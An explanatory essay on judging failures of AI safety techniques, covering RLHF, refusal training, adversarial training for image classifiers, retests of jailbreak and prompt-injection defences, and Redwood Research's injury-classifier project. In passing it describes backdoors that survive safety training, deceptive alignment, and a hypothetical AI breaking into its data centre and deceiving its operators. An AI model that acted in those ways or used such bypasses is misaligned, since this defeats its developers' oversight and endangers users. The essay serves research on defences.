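# How to update when a standard AI safety technique is shown to fail

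## What it means for a safety technique to fail

AI safety training is the stage of development in which developers try to make an AI system behave as they intend, which means being useful, declining requests that would lead to harm, and continuing to do both after release. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing. This gives the model most of its knowledge, but it still behaves erratically and follows instructions poorly, so developers then apply a few standard techniques to shape its behaviour. Researchers keep finding ways in which these techniques fail. Developers have responded by dropping a technique, using it for a narrower purpose, adding other safeguards, or carrying on as before. It is often hard to judge whether the response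 fitted the evidence, partly because the word "fail" covers several different findings.

### The standard techniques

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and use these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally they sample answers from the language model, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula linking scores to choices:

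P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. To show what RLHF and related training do, Lambert gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model without such training supplied the right name but ran on into unrelated scraps of web text, while the model with that training named George W. Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

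Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to comply fully when the user's apparent intent is harmless and to refuse outright when it is not. Developers give the model examples of good answers and good refusals, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing correctly between them. This overlaps with RLHF, since human raters can also reward refusals. Yuan and colleagues consider the method effective against openly malicious requests but brittle where intent is unclear, because the model learns when to refuse but much less about what makes an answer unsafe.

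Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. People, another model or an optimisation algorithm can do the searching. Developers pair each input they find with the response they wanted, train on the pairs, and search again on the updated model. Ordinary training reduces the average error over typical examples, whereas adversarial training reduces the error on the worst examples the search can find. If the search misses a certain kind of failure, the model improves on it only when training on other failures happens to generalise to it.

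### What a developer may be claiming

A developer who reports that one of these techniques "works" may mean that it improves behaviour in ordinary use. This is the average-case claim, and for RLHF the evidence is strong. In *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would produce offensive stereotypes in reply to innocent prompts, and that Meta withdrew its model Galactica within days because of its biased nonsense. ChatGPT, which appeared a couple of weeks after Galactica, had this problem much less. They credit RLHF with the difference, and with making chatbots a viable consumer product.

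The worst-case claim is that the technique holds even when someone tries to defeat it. Narayanan and colleagues consider this kind of training pointless against anyone who can write code or has even a small budget, because such people can obtain a model without the safeguards. They still think it is useful as one of several obstacles to casual misuse. They attribute much of the alarm over jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it not to do) to treating chatbot safety like software security, where one breach can be catastrophic. They prefer to compare it to content moderation on social media, where single lapses usually do little damage, but they concede that this comparison may stop fitting as AI systems gain autonomy.

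A worst-case claim about a safety technique needs to specify the attacker's skill, time and knowledge of the defence. One successful attack refutes the claim that nobody can break the technique, but no number of failed attacks can establish it. An evaluator can test a narrower claim, such as that a skilled team with a week and full knowledge of the defence will not break the technique.

Another kind of claim, a removal claim, is that training has eliminated a bad disposition instead of covering it. This concerns the inside of the model as well as its output. Two models might pass all of a developer's tests, one because it has no tendency to misbehave and the other because its tendency appears only under conditions the tests never create. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites an experiment in which a combination of RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour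 and adversarial training failed to eliminate a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Good average-case results are weak evidence for a removal claim, but people often treat the two as the same.

### Four kinds of failure

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They examine seven general failure modes and find that RLHF is exposed to five. Some of the seven are broad, such as sudden jumps in AI capability, so for reading a single experimental result it is more useful to ask what went wrong with the model's behaviour. Most published results then fall into four categories: bypass, failure to carry over, concealment and a wrong target.

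In a bypass, someone gets past a safeguard that otherwise works. Yuan and colleagues report that o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, refused a request in one wording but fully answered a request for the same information in another. A bypass is strong evidence against a worst-case claim but much weaker evidence against an average-case claim, unless ordinary users find it by accident.

A technique can fail to carry over even without an attacker, when the behavior it trains holds in situations like the training examples but lapses in situations unlike them (out of distribution). Dung and Mai give the example of a model that learns from honesty training to be honest only in familiar settings, and they judge six of the seven techniques they review prone to this failure. How much this weakens an average-case claim depends on where people use the model. If a developer trains a model on conversations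 and then sells it as an agent that carries out tasks by itself, the old evidence covers only part of the model's ordinary use.

With concealment, the bad behaviour remains but no longer shows up when developers look for it. Training can cause this even if the model isn't scheming, by suppressing the behaviour only in the situations it covers. Dung and Mai also discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a capable model behaves well during training to avoid being modified, then acts differently in deployment. They call the evidence for this recent and tentative. Either way, test scores go up, as they would if the technique had worked.

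A technique has the wrong target when training improves what it measures, but the measure doesn't match what the developers want. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective" and warns of over-optimisation, where further training raises the score while the answers stop improving or get worse. One known symptom is a bias related to answer length. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF also assumes raters can recognise a good answer, which becomes doubtful once a model works beyond the raters' competence. This kind of failure harms ordinary users, so it directly weakens the claim about average-case behaviour, and more of the same training may well make things worse.

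### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a result counts against a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines the odds of a hypothesis as its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

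The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio near 1 means the result is weak evidence, however dramatic it looks, and a ratio far below 1 means it is strong evidence against the claim.

Suppose a developer assigns 80% probability each to the worst-case claim and the average-case claim for a defence. Researchers then break the defence in an adaptive evaluation, which tests it against an opponent who knows the defence and adjusts to it. The probabilities here are illustrative.

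| | Worst-case claim | Average-case claim |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the test | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of a break if the claim is true | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Probability of a break if the claim is false | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.056 | 0.895 |
| Odds after the test | 0.22 | 3.58 |
| Probability after the test | about 18% | about 78% |

The same break nearly eliminates confidence in one claim but barely lowers confidence in the average-case claim. The difference comes from the 0.85. A determined expert can usually break even a model that behaves very well in ordinary use, so a break is likely whether or not the average-case claim is true.

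The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who started at 50% on the worst-case claim would end at about 5%, and someone who started at 95% would still be at 51%. According to the encyclopedia, people with different starting beliefs can often agree on the likelihoods, which at least shows them where their disagreement lies. In AI safety, they may well disagree about the likelihoods too.

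The same arithmetic applies when a defence passes a test. With the table's figures, surviving the adaptive evaluation would have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.10 and would raise belief in the worst-case claim from 80% to about 97%. Surviving a fixed list of old attacks can be much weaker evidence. If a sound defence survives such a list 99% of the time and an unsound one survives it 90% of the time, passing raises belief only from 80% to about 81%. What a developer should do also depends on the harm a failure could cause and on the alternatives.

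### Which part failed

The calculation above treats a break as evidence about the technique alone. But a result also depends on how well the developers trained the model and how the researchers set up the test. The method may be sound, but the developers may have searched for too few failures or hired careless raters. The automatic grader may have marked harmless answers as harmful, or the attackers may have had access to the model that no real user would have. Narayanan and colleagues remark that RLHF is hard to get right, and that some chatbots have done harm despite it.

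Philosophers of science call this the Duhem-Quine problem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself, because deriving a prediction requires many other assumptions, including some about the instruments. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. Duhem's main example was the Newtonian theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought such a result would refute the particle hypothesis. Duhem replied that it showed only that the system of assumptions as a whole was wrong, and that physicists could have kept the particle hypothesis and changed other assumptions if they had wanted to.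 The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

Scientists do use this freedom, with mixed results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how astronomers responded when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and so found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein later explained the discrepancy. Gershman (2019) observes that psychologists commonly regard rescuing a theory this way as a flaw in human reasoning, although Neptune shows that it can also lead to discoveries.

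Duhem left the choice of what to give up to scientists' "good sense", which is little help when two people disagree and each believes they have it. The philosopher Larry Laudan answered the more sceptical readings of the problem by separating what is logically possible from what is reasonable. One can always save a favourite theory by blaming something else, but that doesn't make every such rescue equally reasonable.

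Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, tried to calculate how to divide the blame for a failed prediction between a theory and an auxiliary assumption. He used a nineteenth-century mismatch between Newton's theory and the observed motion of the moon. Dorling gives the theory a probability of 90%, and gives 60% to the auxiliary assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too small to matter. After the mismatch, the theory falls only to 89.7%, while the auxiliary assumption falls to about 0.3%. The auxiliary assumption still takes most of the blame if it starts out more probable than the theory. Newton's theory loses so little because almost none of its rivals could explain the moon's motion either.

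A safety technique rarely has that protection, because a break is very likely if the method doesn't make models robust. But a break lowers confidence in the method less when the developers may have applied it badly. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the method is sound and an independent 80% chance that the developers applied it competently. Suppose also that the probability of a break is 0.05 if both are true and 0.9 otherwise. After a break, the probability that the method is sound falls to about 49%, as does the probability that it was applied competently. If competent application had been certain, the probability that the method is sound would have fallen to about 18%.

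*The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) objects that this standard Bayesian way of dividing the blame begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and it offers a different solution. In practice, someone also has to supply the probabilities, and a developer who is attached to a method can always protect it by deciding after the fact that it was probably poorly executed.

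The best defence against that is separate evidence about the execution and the test. Auxiliary assumptions can be tested too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses. If an independent audit had first raised confidence in the execution to 99%, the same break would lower confidence in the method to about 21%. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a problem from the symptoms of the whole body, and not to a watchmaker, who can take the mechanism apart. AI developers can sometimes isolate one part, as the watchmaker does. Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with a newer method using two released models that differed in many respects, but they also trained a pair with the same architecture, the same initial training data and the same later training except for the safety method. A difference in safety within that pair is much harder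 to attribute to anything other than the safety method.

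## Defences against manipulated images: most discarded, adversarial training kept

Researchers have been testing worst-case claims on image classifiers for longer than on chatbots. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a slight change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the network label it wrongly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2016) made a network mislabel photographs by changing each colour value by no more than one step on a scale from 0 to 255.

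Many defences followed, but most gave little or no protection when other researchers retested them. Adversarial training held up when retested and is still the most widely studied defence, although it has never solved the problem.

### How adversarial training works

Any test of a defence needs a limit on how far the attacker may alter a picture, since an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. In much of the research, the pictures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and the attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Researchers report ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures that the network labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the limit. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this research, an undefended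 network has an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective of adversarial training as:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the picture, chosen from the set S of changes within the attacker's limit. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is, θ is the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and E is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data. In the inner part, an attacker picks the permitted change to each picture that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, a developer picks the parameters that keep the resulting average loss as low as possible.

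Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a search called projected gradient descent. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The search moves every value a small step in that direction, pulls back any that exceed the limit, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, they took seven steps for each picture and trained the network on the altered pictures.

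The quality of this search matters a great deal. Networks trained with a cruder one-step search learned to handle the pictures that search produced but gained no robustness against the longer search. The longer search kept reaching almost the same loss when restarted from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, which suggests that it seldom misses a change that would raise the loss much more.

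"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under the strongest attack tried. The network's accuracy on unmanipulated images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training. The paper called the network's robustness "still far from satisfactory" and invited other researchers to attack it.

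### Defences that failed on retesting

In defensive distillation, a developer trains one network, records the probabilities it gives to each category, and trains a second network to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that on one network this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to under 0.5%. The next summer Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, defeated it on 96.4% of images with a slightly modified attack. Within weeks they had raised that to 100%.

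The original paper already contained the explanation. Papernot and colleagues had found that distillation made the gradients about 10³⁰ times smaller, and they credited the improvement to this. The attacks of the time followed the gradient, so with almost no gradient they got stuck and missed pictures that could still fool the network.

This mistake was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. The retest defeated six of these seven completely and one partly. The developers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but the retest cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

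Athalye and colleagues also gave authors a list of signs that a test attack is working badly. An attacker who can see inside the network should do at least as well as one who can't, and an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed. If a test shows otherwise, the attack's failure is hardly evidence for the defence.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose developers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. When they retested thirteen defences from leading conferences, however, they got past every one. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind these defences confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

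Many of the original tests were called adaptive but were barely adapted to the defence being tested. Some authors reused someone else's attack on an earlier defence. Others gave the attack a goal it could meet without fooling the defence. One paper seemed so careful that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected its defence to hold, but the accuracy of one version of the defence under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

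Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen papers because each illustrated a different idea, so they were not a random sample, but the team did report on every defence it picked. The result still lowers the value of tests that researchers run on their own defences. Researchers rarely publish a defence that fails their own tests, so passing them is very weak evidence that a published defence is sound, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

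### Why adversarial training survived

The claims of only two of the nine defences from 2018 held up, those of adversarial training and a variant of it with weaker results. The table compares adversarial training with three rivals on CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 8 steps out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues retested mixup inference, and Athalye and colleagues retested the others.

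| Defence | Robust accuracy reported | Robust accuracy on retest |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (cleans up each picture first) | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding (recodes the colour values), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Mixup inference (blends each picture with others) | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial training alone | 45.8% | 47% |

Mądry and colleagues had reported a modest robust accuracy because they had used a strong attack from the start, so a retest could lower it only slightly. Their method trains the network on images found by the same kind of search that a serious attacker would run, and it doesn't rely on hiding the gradient. Adversarial training with thermometer encoding was much less robust than adversarial training alone, because its developers had trained against a weaker search. Mixup inference added almost nothing to the 42.5% robust accuracy of the network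 it was applied to.

Adversarial training has also kept improving. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%, while the entry for Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry dates from 2024, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher robust accuracy, 76.63%, for a randomised network without adversarial training. That figure comes from a different automatic test, so it is not directly comparable with the leaderboard, and randomised defences have often done poorly when retested.

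A network with a robust accuracy of 74% still misclassifies about one picture in four under attack. Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, at the usual limit, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, they were 17.5 points less accurate. Training against one kind of change also gives only limited protection against other kinds. The claim that has held up is that adversarial training makes a stated kind of attack fail much more often, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. This is narrower than the claim by Mądry and colleagues that secure neural networks were within reach.

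### Rules, leaderboards and proofs

The failures led researchers to agree on how to test a defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues set out rules for authors and reviewers in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The group included Papernot, whose defensive distillation had failed, and Mądry, whose adversarial training had held up.

Their rules start from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Like cryptographers, authors should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Critics must keep to the threat model too, since an attack that breaks its limits doesn't refute the claim. Once the defence is complete, its authors should try as hard as they can to defeat it.

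Random testing is no substitute for this. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

Rules still depend on each author applying them carefully, so researchers also built a shared test. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as safe only if all four fail. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack in *RobustBench* to compare more than 120 networks.

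A fixed test can miss flaws in a defence. Tramèr and colleagues state the problem as an informal theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks it. AutoAttack's developers had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while hand-made attacks succeeded completely. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard lists the lowest known accuracy beside AutoAttack's. For one network, AutoAttack gave an accuracy of 71.28%, but the lowest known figure is 64.20%.

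*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that, at the usual limit on how much an image may be changed, AutoAttack alters images so strongly that simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which would stop most such attacks in practice. This is a good reason not to treat the benchmark's scores as a measure of real danger, but a weaker reason to trust detectors, since several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated were detectors. Carlini and colleagues accept that limits of this kind don't match real threats well, but argue that a network that fails even here will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions.

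A provable defence comes with a mathematical proof, for a given picture, that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer, so no later attack within that limit can overturn the result. Networks with this guarantee can be less accurate on unaltered pictures. One from 2020, listed on RobustBench, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, very close to the 32.64% measured with AutoAttack, but it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

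### The same mistakes with language models

Much of this research has since moved to language models, where defences are meant to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of these defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. They conclude that the field had overlooked the lessons from image classifiers, and that it tested defences against adaptive attacks less well than image researchers had a decade earlier. Researchers commonly tested against a fixed collection of old attacks, or ran general-purpose attack software without adapting it to the defence.

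Part of the explanation is that good tests are harder to run on text than on images. A cheap automatic search finds damaging changes to an image better than any person can, but skilled people still regularly beat automatic searches on text, and their time is expensive.

This difference also limits how far the success of adversarial training carries over to language models. The min-max objective needs a defined set S of permitted changes and a good way to search it. A jailbreak can be almost any text, so S has no useful boundary, and developers train on the attacks they already know. Three of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested relied on this kind of training, and none of the twelve withstood the retest. Some years earlier, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried adversarial training on a text classifier that detected descriptions of injuries.

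Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on attacking and defending language models is not progressing. They point out that even the small, well-defined problem of slightly altered pictures remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the problems with language models are harder in every respect. Researchers have no formal definition of harmful output, so they often leave the judgement to another language model, which makes mistakes and may also be open to attack. Companies change their models without saying so, so nobody can repeat a test on the same system. Rando and colleagues want researchers who aim to advance the science to work on narrow, precisely stated problems, as image researchers did.

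Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. They think newer models seem harder to attack than older ones because average-case behaviour has improved, while worst-case security has barely improved. Others say that developers don't need a perfect defence, because layers of safeguards, such as the filters companies put around chat models, can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these safeguards have clearly helped to protect users, but they worry that a complicated and secret system is hard for outsiders to test, so nobody really knows how secure it is.

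A similar argument for imperfect defences is that they make attacks take more effort. Researchers who retest defences tend to give this little weight. Athalye and colleagues wrote that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Nasr and colleagues allow their attackers a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break.

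That is the right approach for a worst-case claim. But a developer may only want an obstacle to casual misuse, which is the role Narayanan and colleagues saw for safety training, and then the developer needs to know how much effort an attack takes. A defence that takes several days of expert work to break would deter a lot of people, unless one expert publishes a method that everyone else can copy, while one that takes ten seconds to break will deter nobody. So a defence that fails a retest may still be worth keeping, provided its developer measures how much effort it demands of attackers and claims nothing more.

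Newer work has begun to measure how far fixed tests overstate protection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences against prompt injection and recorded the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On a Llama model the gap was 11.5 points, so the average for the two models was 15.8. Some of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen from cases where the model was vulnerable.

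He and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Each of the six adaptive attacks they tried succeeded less than 10% of the time. This is better evidence than passing a fixed list of attacks, but nearly all of the thirteen defences from 2020 had also passed their authors' adaptive tests. A retest by people who did not help build the defence would be much stronger evidence.

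## Redwood Research's injury classifier: a result its authors marked down

In 2021 Redwood Research, then a new nonprofit, tried to make adversarial training work on language, where an attacker may write almost anything. Its researchers wanted to filter a story-writing model's output without ever letting through a sentence in which someone gets hurt. They fell well short, and later admitted that they had first made the result sound better than it was. They mostly blamed the way they had carried out adversarial training rather than the method itself. That may have been fair, or it may have been a way of protecting the method.

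### Why injuries in fan fiction

The system had to read three sentences of a story and add a fourth without introducing any new injury. The researchers treated each fictional injury as a catastrophe, as practice for AI systems that could cause real ones.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, explained the comparison in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. With a powerful AI system, people may be unable to tell whether an action is good. The project set that difficulty aside by using a task almost anyone can judge, recognising an injury in a story. It focused on high stakes, where people may not have time to check every action after the system is released, and a single bad one may do permanent damage. Ziegler also wanted a task that no computer program could mark, because researchers with an automatic marker might come to rely on checking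 millions of outputs, which they could not do if each check needed a person.

The team measured how often the system failed on ordinary stories and how long it took someone to make it fail on purpose. Ziegler connected each measure to a way a deceptive model might misbehave. The model might wait for a clear sign that training was over, so testers have to look for unusual inputs that set it off. Or it might misbehave at random, but so rarely that nobody would notice during testing, in which case only an extremely low failure rate on ordinary inputs is reassuring.

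### How the filter worked

In *Redwood Research's current project*, the group announced that it would start with a classifier instead of a single model that avoided describing injuries by itself. One language model, fine-tuned on fan fiction, generated continuations. The classifier, a smaller model, estimated the probability that each one contained a new injury. The system discarded any continuation that scored above a threshold and tried again, up to 100 times.

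In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) counted anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut as an injury, along with illness and death. They set the classifier's threshold at about 0.2%, which was so strict that the filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. Quality fell only slightly. Raters preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, and 50% would have meant no loss.

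The team first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%, and GPT-3 paraphrased these passages to produce more. In the last round, contractors rewrote violent passages using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The three rounds added 1,492 handwritten examples, 12,514 paraphrases and 4,904 rewrites. Each time, the team removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so that any difference between the classifiers would come from the kind of data, not the amount.

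### Harder to attack, but no better on ordinary stories

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in a random sample | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of filtered continuations with an injury | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |

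Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took. This is a real gain, but a small one for a project that aimed at no failures, since a contractor without the tool still needed only 44 minutes on average (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). The abstract in the NeurIPS listing of *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* reports a tripling of the time without the tool, but the final paper reduced this to a doubling.

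Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The random sample held 100,033 continuations, and the four classifiers (the baseline and one after each round) each missed only two or three of the injuries in it. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected even a halving of the failure rate, so it is weak evidence that the training had no effect on them. It is better evidence about the source of the low failure rate, because the baseline classifier had a similar rate before any adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues give much of the credit to the strict threshold. They also doubt that such a threshold would have as little downside on other tasks. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the system can discard most of its attempts.

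The failures seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which one each attack had fooled. The worst of the ten that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. However, one rater and ten examples per classifier are weak evidence, and the researchers themselves found plainer injuries that the contractors had missed.

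### The follow-up

By August 2022 Ziegler had told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The next month he published a longer reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), on the forum LessWrong under his username, dmz. He wrote that the group's first blog post had been too positive in tone and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. The group had also added a notice to that post to alert later readers to the correction.

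The group had run more tests since the paper, and both of the main results made the classifier look worse. The classifier had failed to fit its roughly 6,000 adversarial examples, which Ziegler attributed to the model's small size. With the cut-off at 50%, it also classed more than 99% of held-out rewrites as harmless, although most of the rewrites in the training data contained injuries. The real filter used a far stricter cut-off and would have caught more of the held-out rewrites, but the classifier had apparently learned very little about what made these passages violent.

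The other result was a single continuation that Ziegler's colleague Nate Thomas took about 40 minutes to produce. A character dies violently within its first few words, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury. That was below even the strict threshold, so the filter would have let it through.

Thomas was free to write the continuation himself, whereas in normal use the story-writing model would have to produce it, and it might never write anything like that. But as Ziegler had said in the interview, a story-writing model that was trying to get something past the filter would choose the continuation too. The passage therefore counts against the worst-case claim but hardly affects the estimate for ordinary stories.

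A commenter, Quintin Pope, pointed out that GPT-3 recognised the violence in the passage when asked to go through it step by step. Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had made the passage to fool a different model. To compare the two models, someone would have to attack GPT-3 with the same tools and see how long it took to fool.

Years later, in Shlegeris and Greenblatt, *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris recalls that the group felt pressure to project strength and competence, partly because it was competing with the AI company Anthropic for staff. He also says that the correction came after people complained about the first version. The group had misled itself as well. In late 2021 it judged that the project had gone pretty well and decided to split its research between adversarial training and a new line of work, a judgement he now thinks was probably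 premature.

### Was it fair to blame the execution?

Ziegler did not consider the project a clean negative result, because poor choices in the training could explain the failure. This is a practical example of the Duhem-Quine problem. He listed what the group would change, which makes his explanation unusually easy to examine.

The contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases. The classifier therefore rarely trained on the kind of blatant violence Thomas later used. Ziegler would instead have rewarded the contractors for the worst failures they could find. The group also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, and many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. More frequent updates would have forced them to try something else. Ziegler suspected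 that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style.

Ziegler also wanted a different task, because the classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence, which would show a lack of ability rather than bad intentions. The group was worried about catastrophes that would require skill, such as an AI system breaking into the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false information. He proposed counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the story-writing model to avoid them. A model too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, and a model that could describe one should be able to learn not to.

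Most of these points rest on facts that hold regardless of anyone's loyalty to the method. The group updated the classifier only once, and it gave the contractors those instructions. It is less certain that better choices would have produced a robust classifier, and Ziegler labelled that part of the post "informed speculation". There are good reasons to change the task, but that remedy is more doubtful. A narrower definition of injury would also turn some of the old failures into successes, and a model that passed the new test would not have met the original aim.

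The failure should still have lowered confidence in adversarial training a little. Success would have been strong evidence that the method can reach very high reliability, so failure must be at least some evidence that it can't. The size of the drop depends on how likely a first attempt was to succeed if the method can work. Suppose someone thought there was a 60% chance that the method could reach that reliability, and that an attempt would always fail if it couldn't. If a first attempt with a workable method had a 15% chance of success, failure lowers their confidence from 60% to 56%. If that first attempt had a 60% chance of success, failure lowers their confidence to about 38%.

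The group seems to have expected more than 15%. Ziegler told Filan they had thought they might reach many nines of reliability (99.99% or better), and Shlegeris says the project went "surprisingly badly". Some of that surprise came from mistakes they hadn't known they were making. But without a forecast written down beforehand, it is easy to decide after a failure that the attempt never had much chance.

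Research on image classifiers also gave reason to doubt that a few thousand examples written by contractors would be enough, however well the group used them. Image researchers had automatic searches, a precise limit on the attacker and years of practice, and their networks still failed often. Ziegler does not discuss this record in the follow-up. He concludes that nobody should expect robustness to come easily in hard settings, but he thinks the project gives little evidence about easier settings and better execution. The group remained excited about adversarial training and called it one of the most promising routes to safety when the stakes are high.

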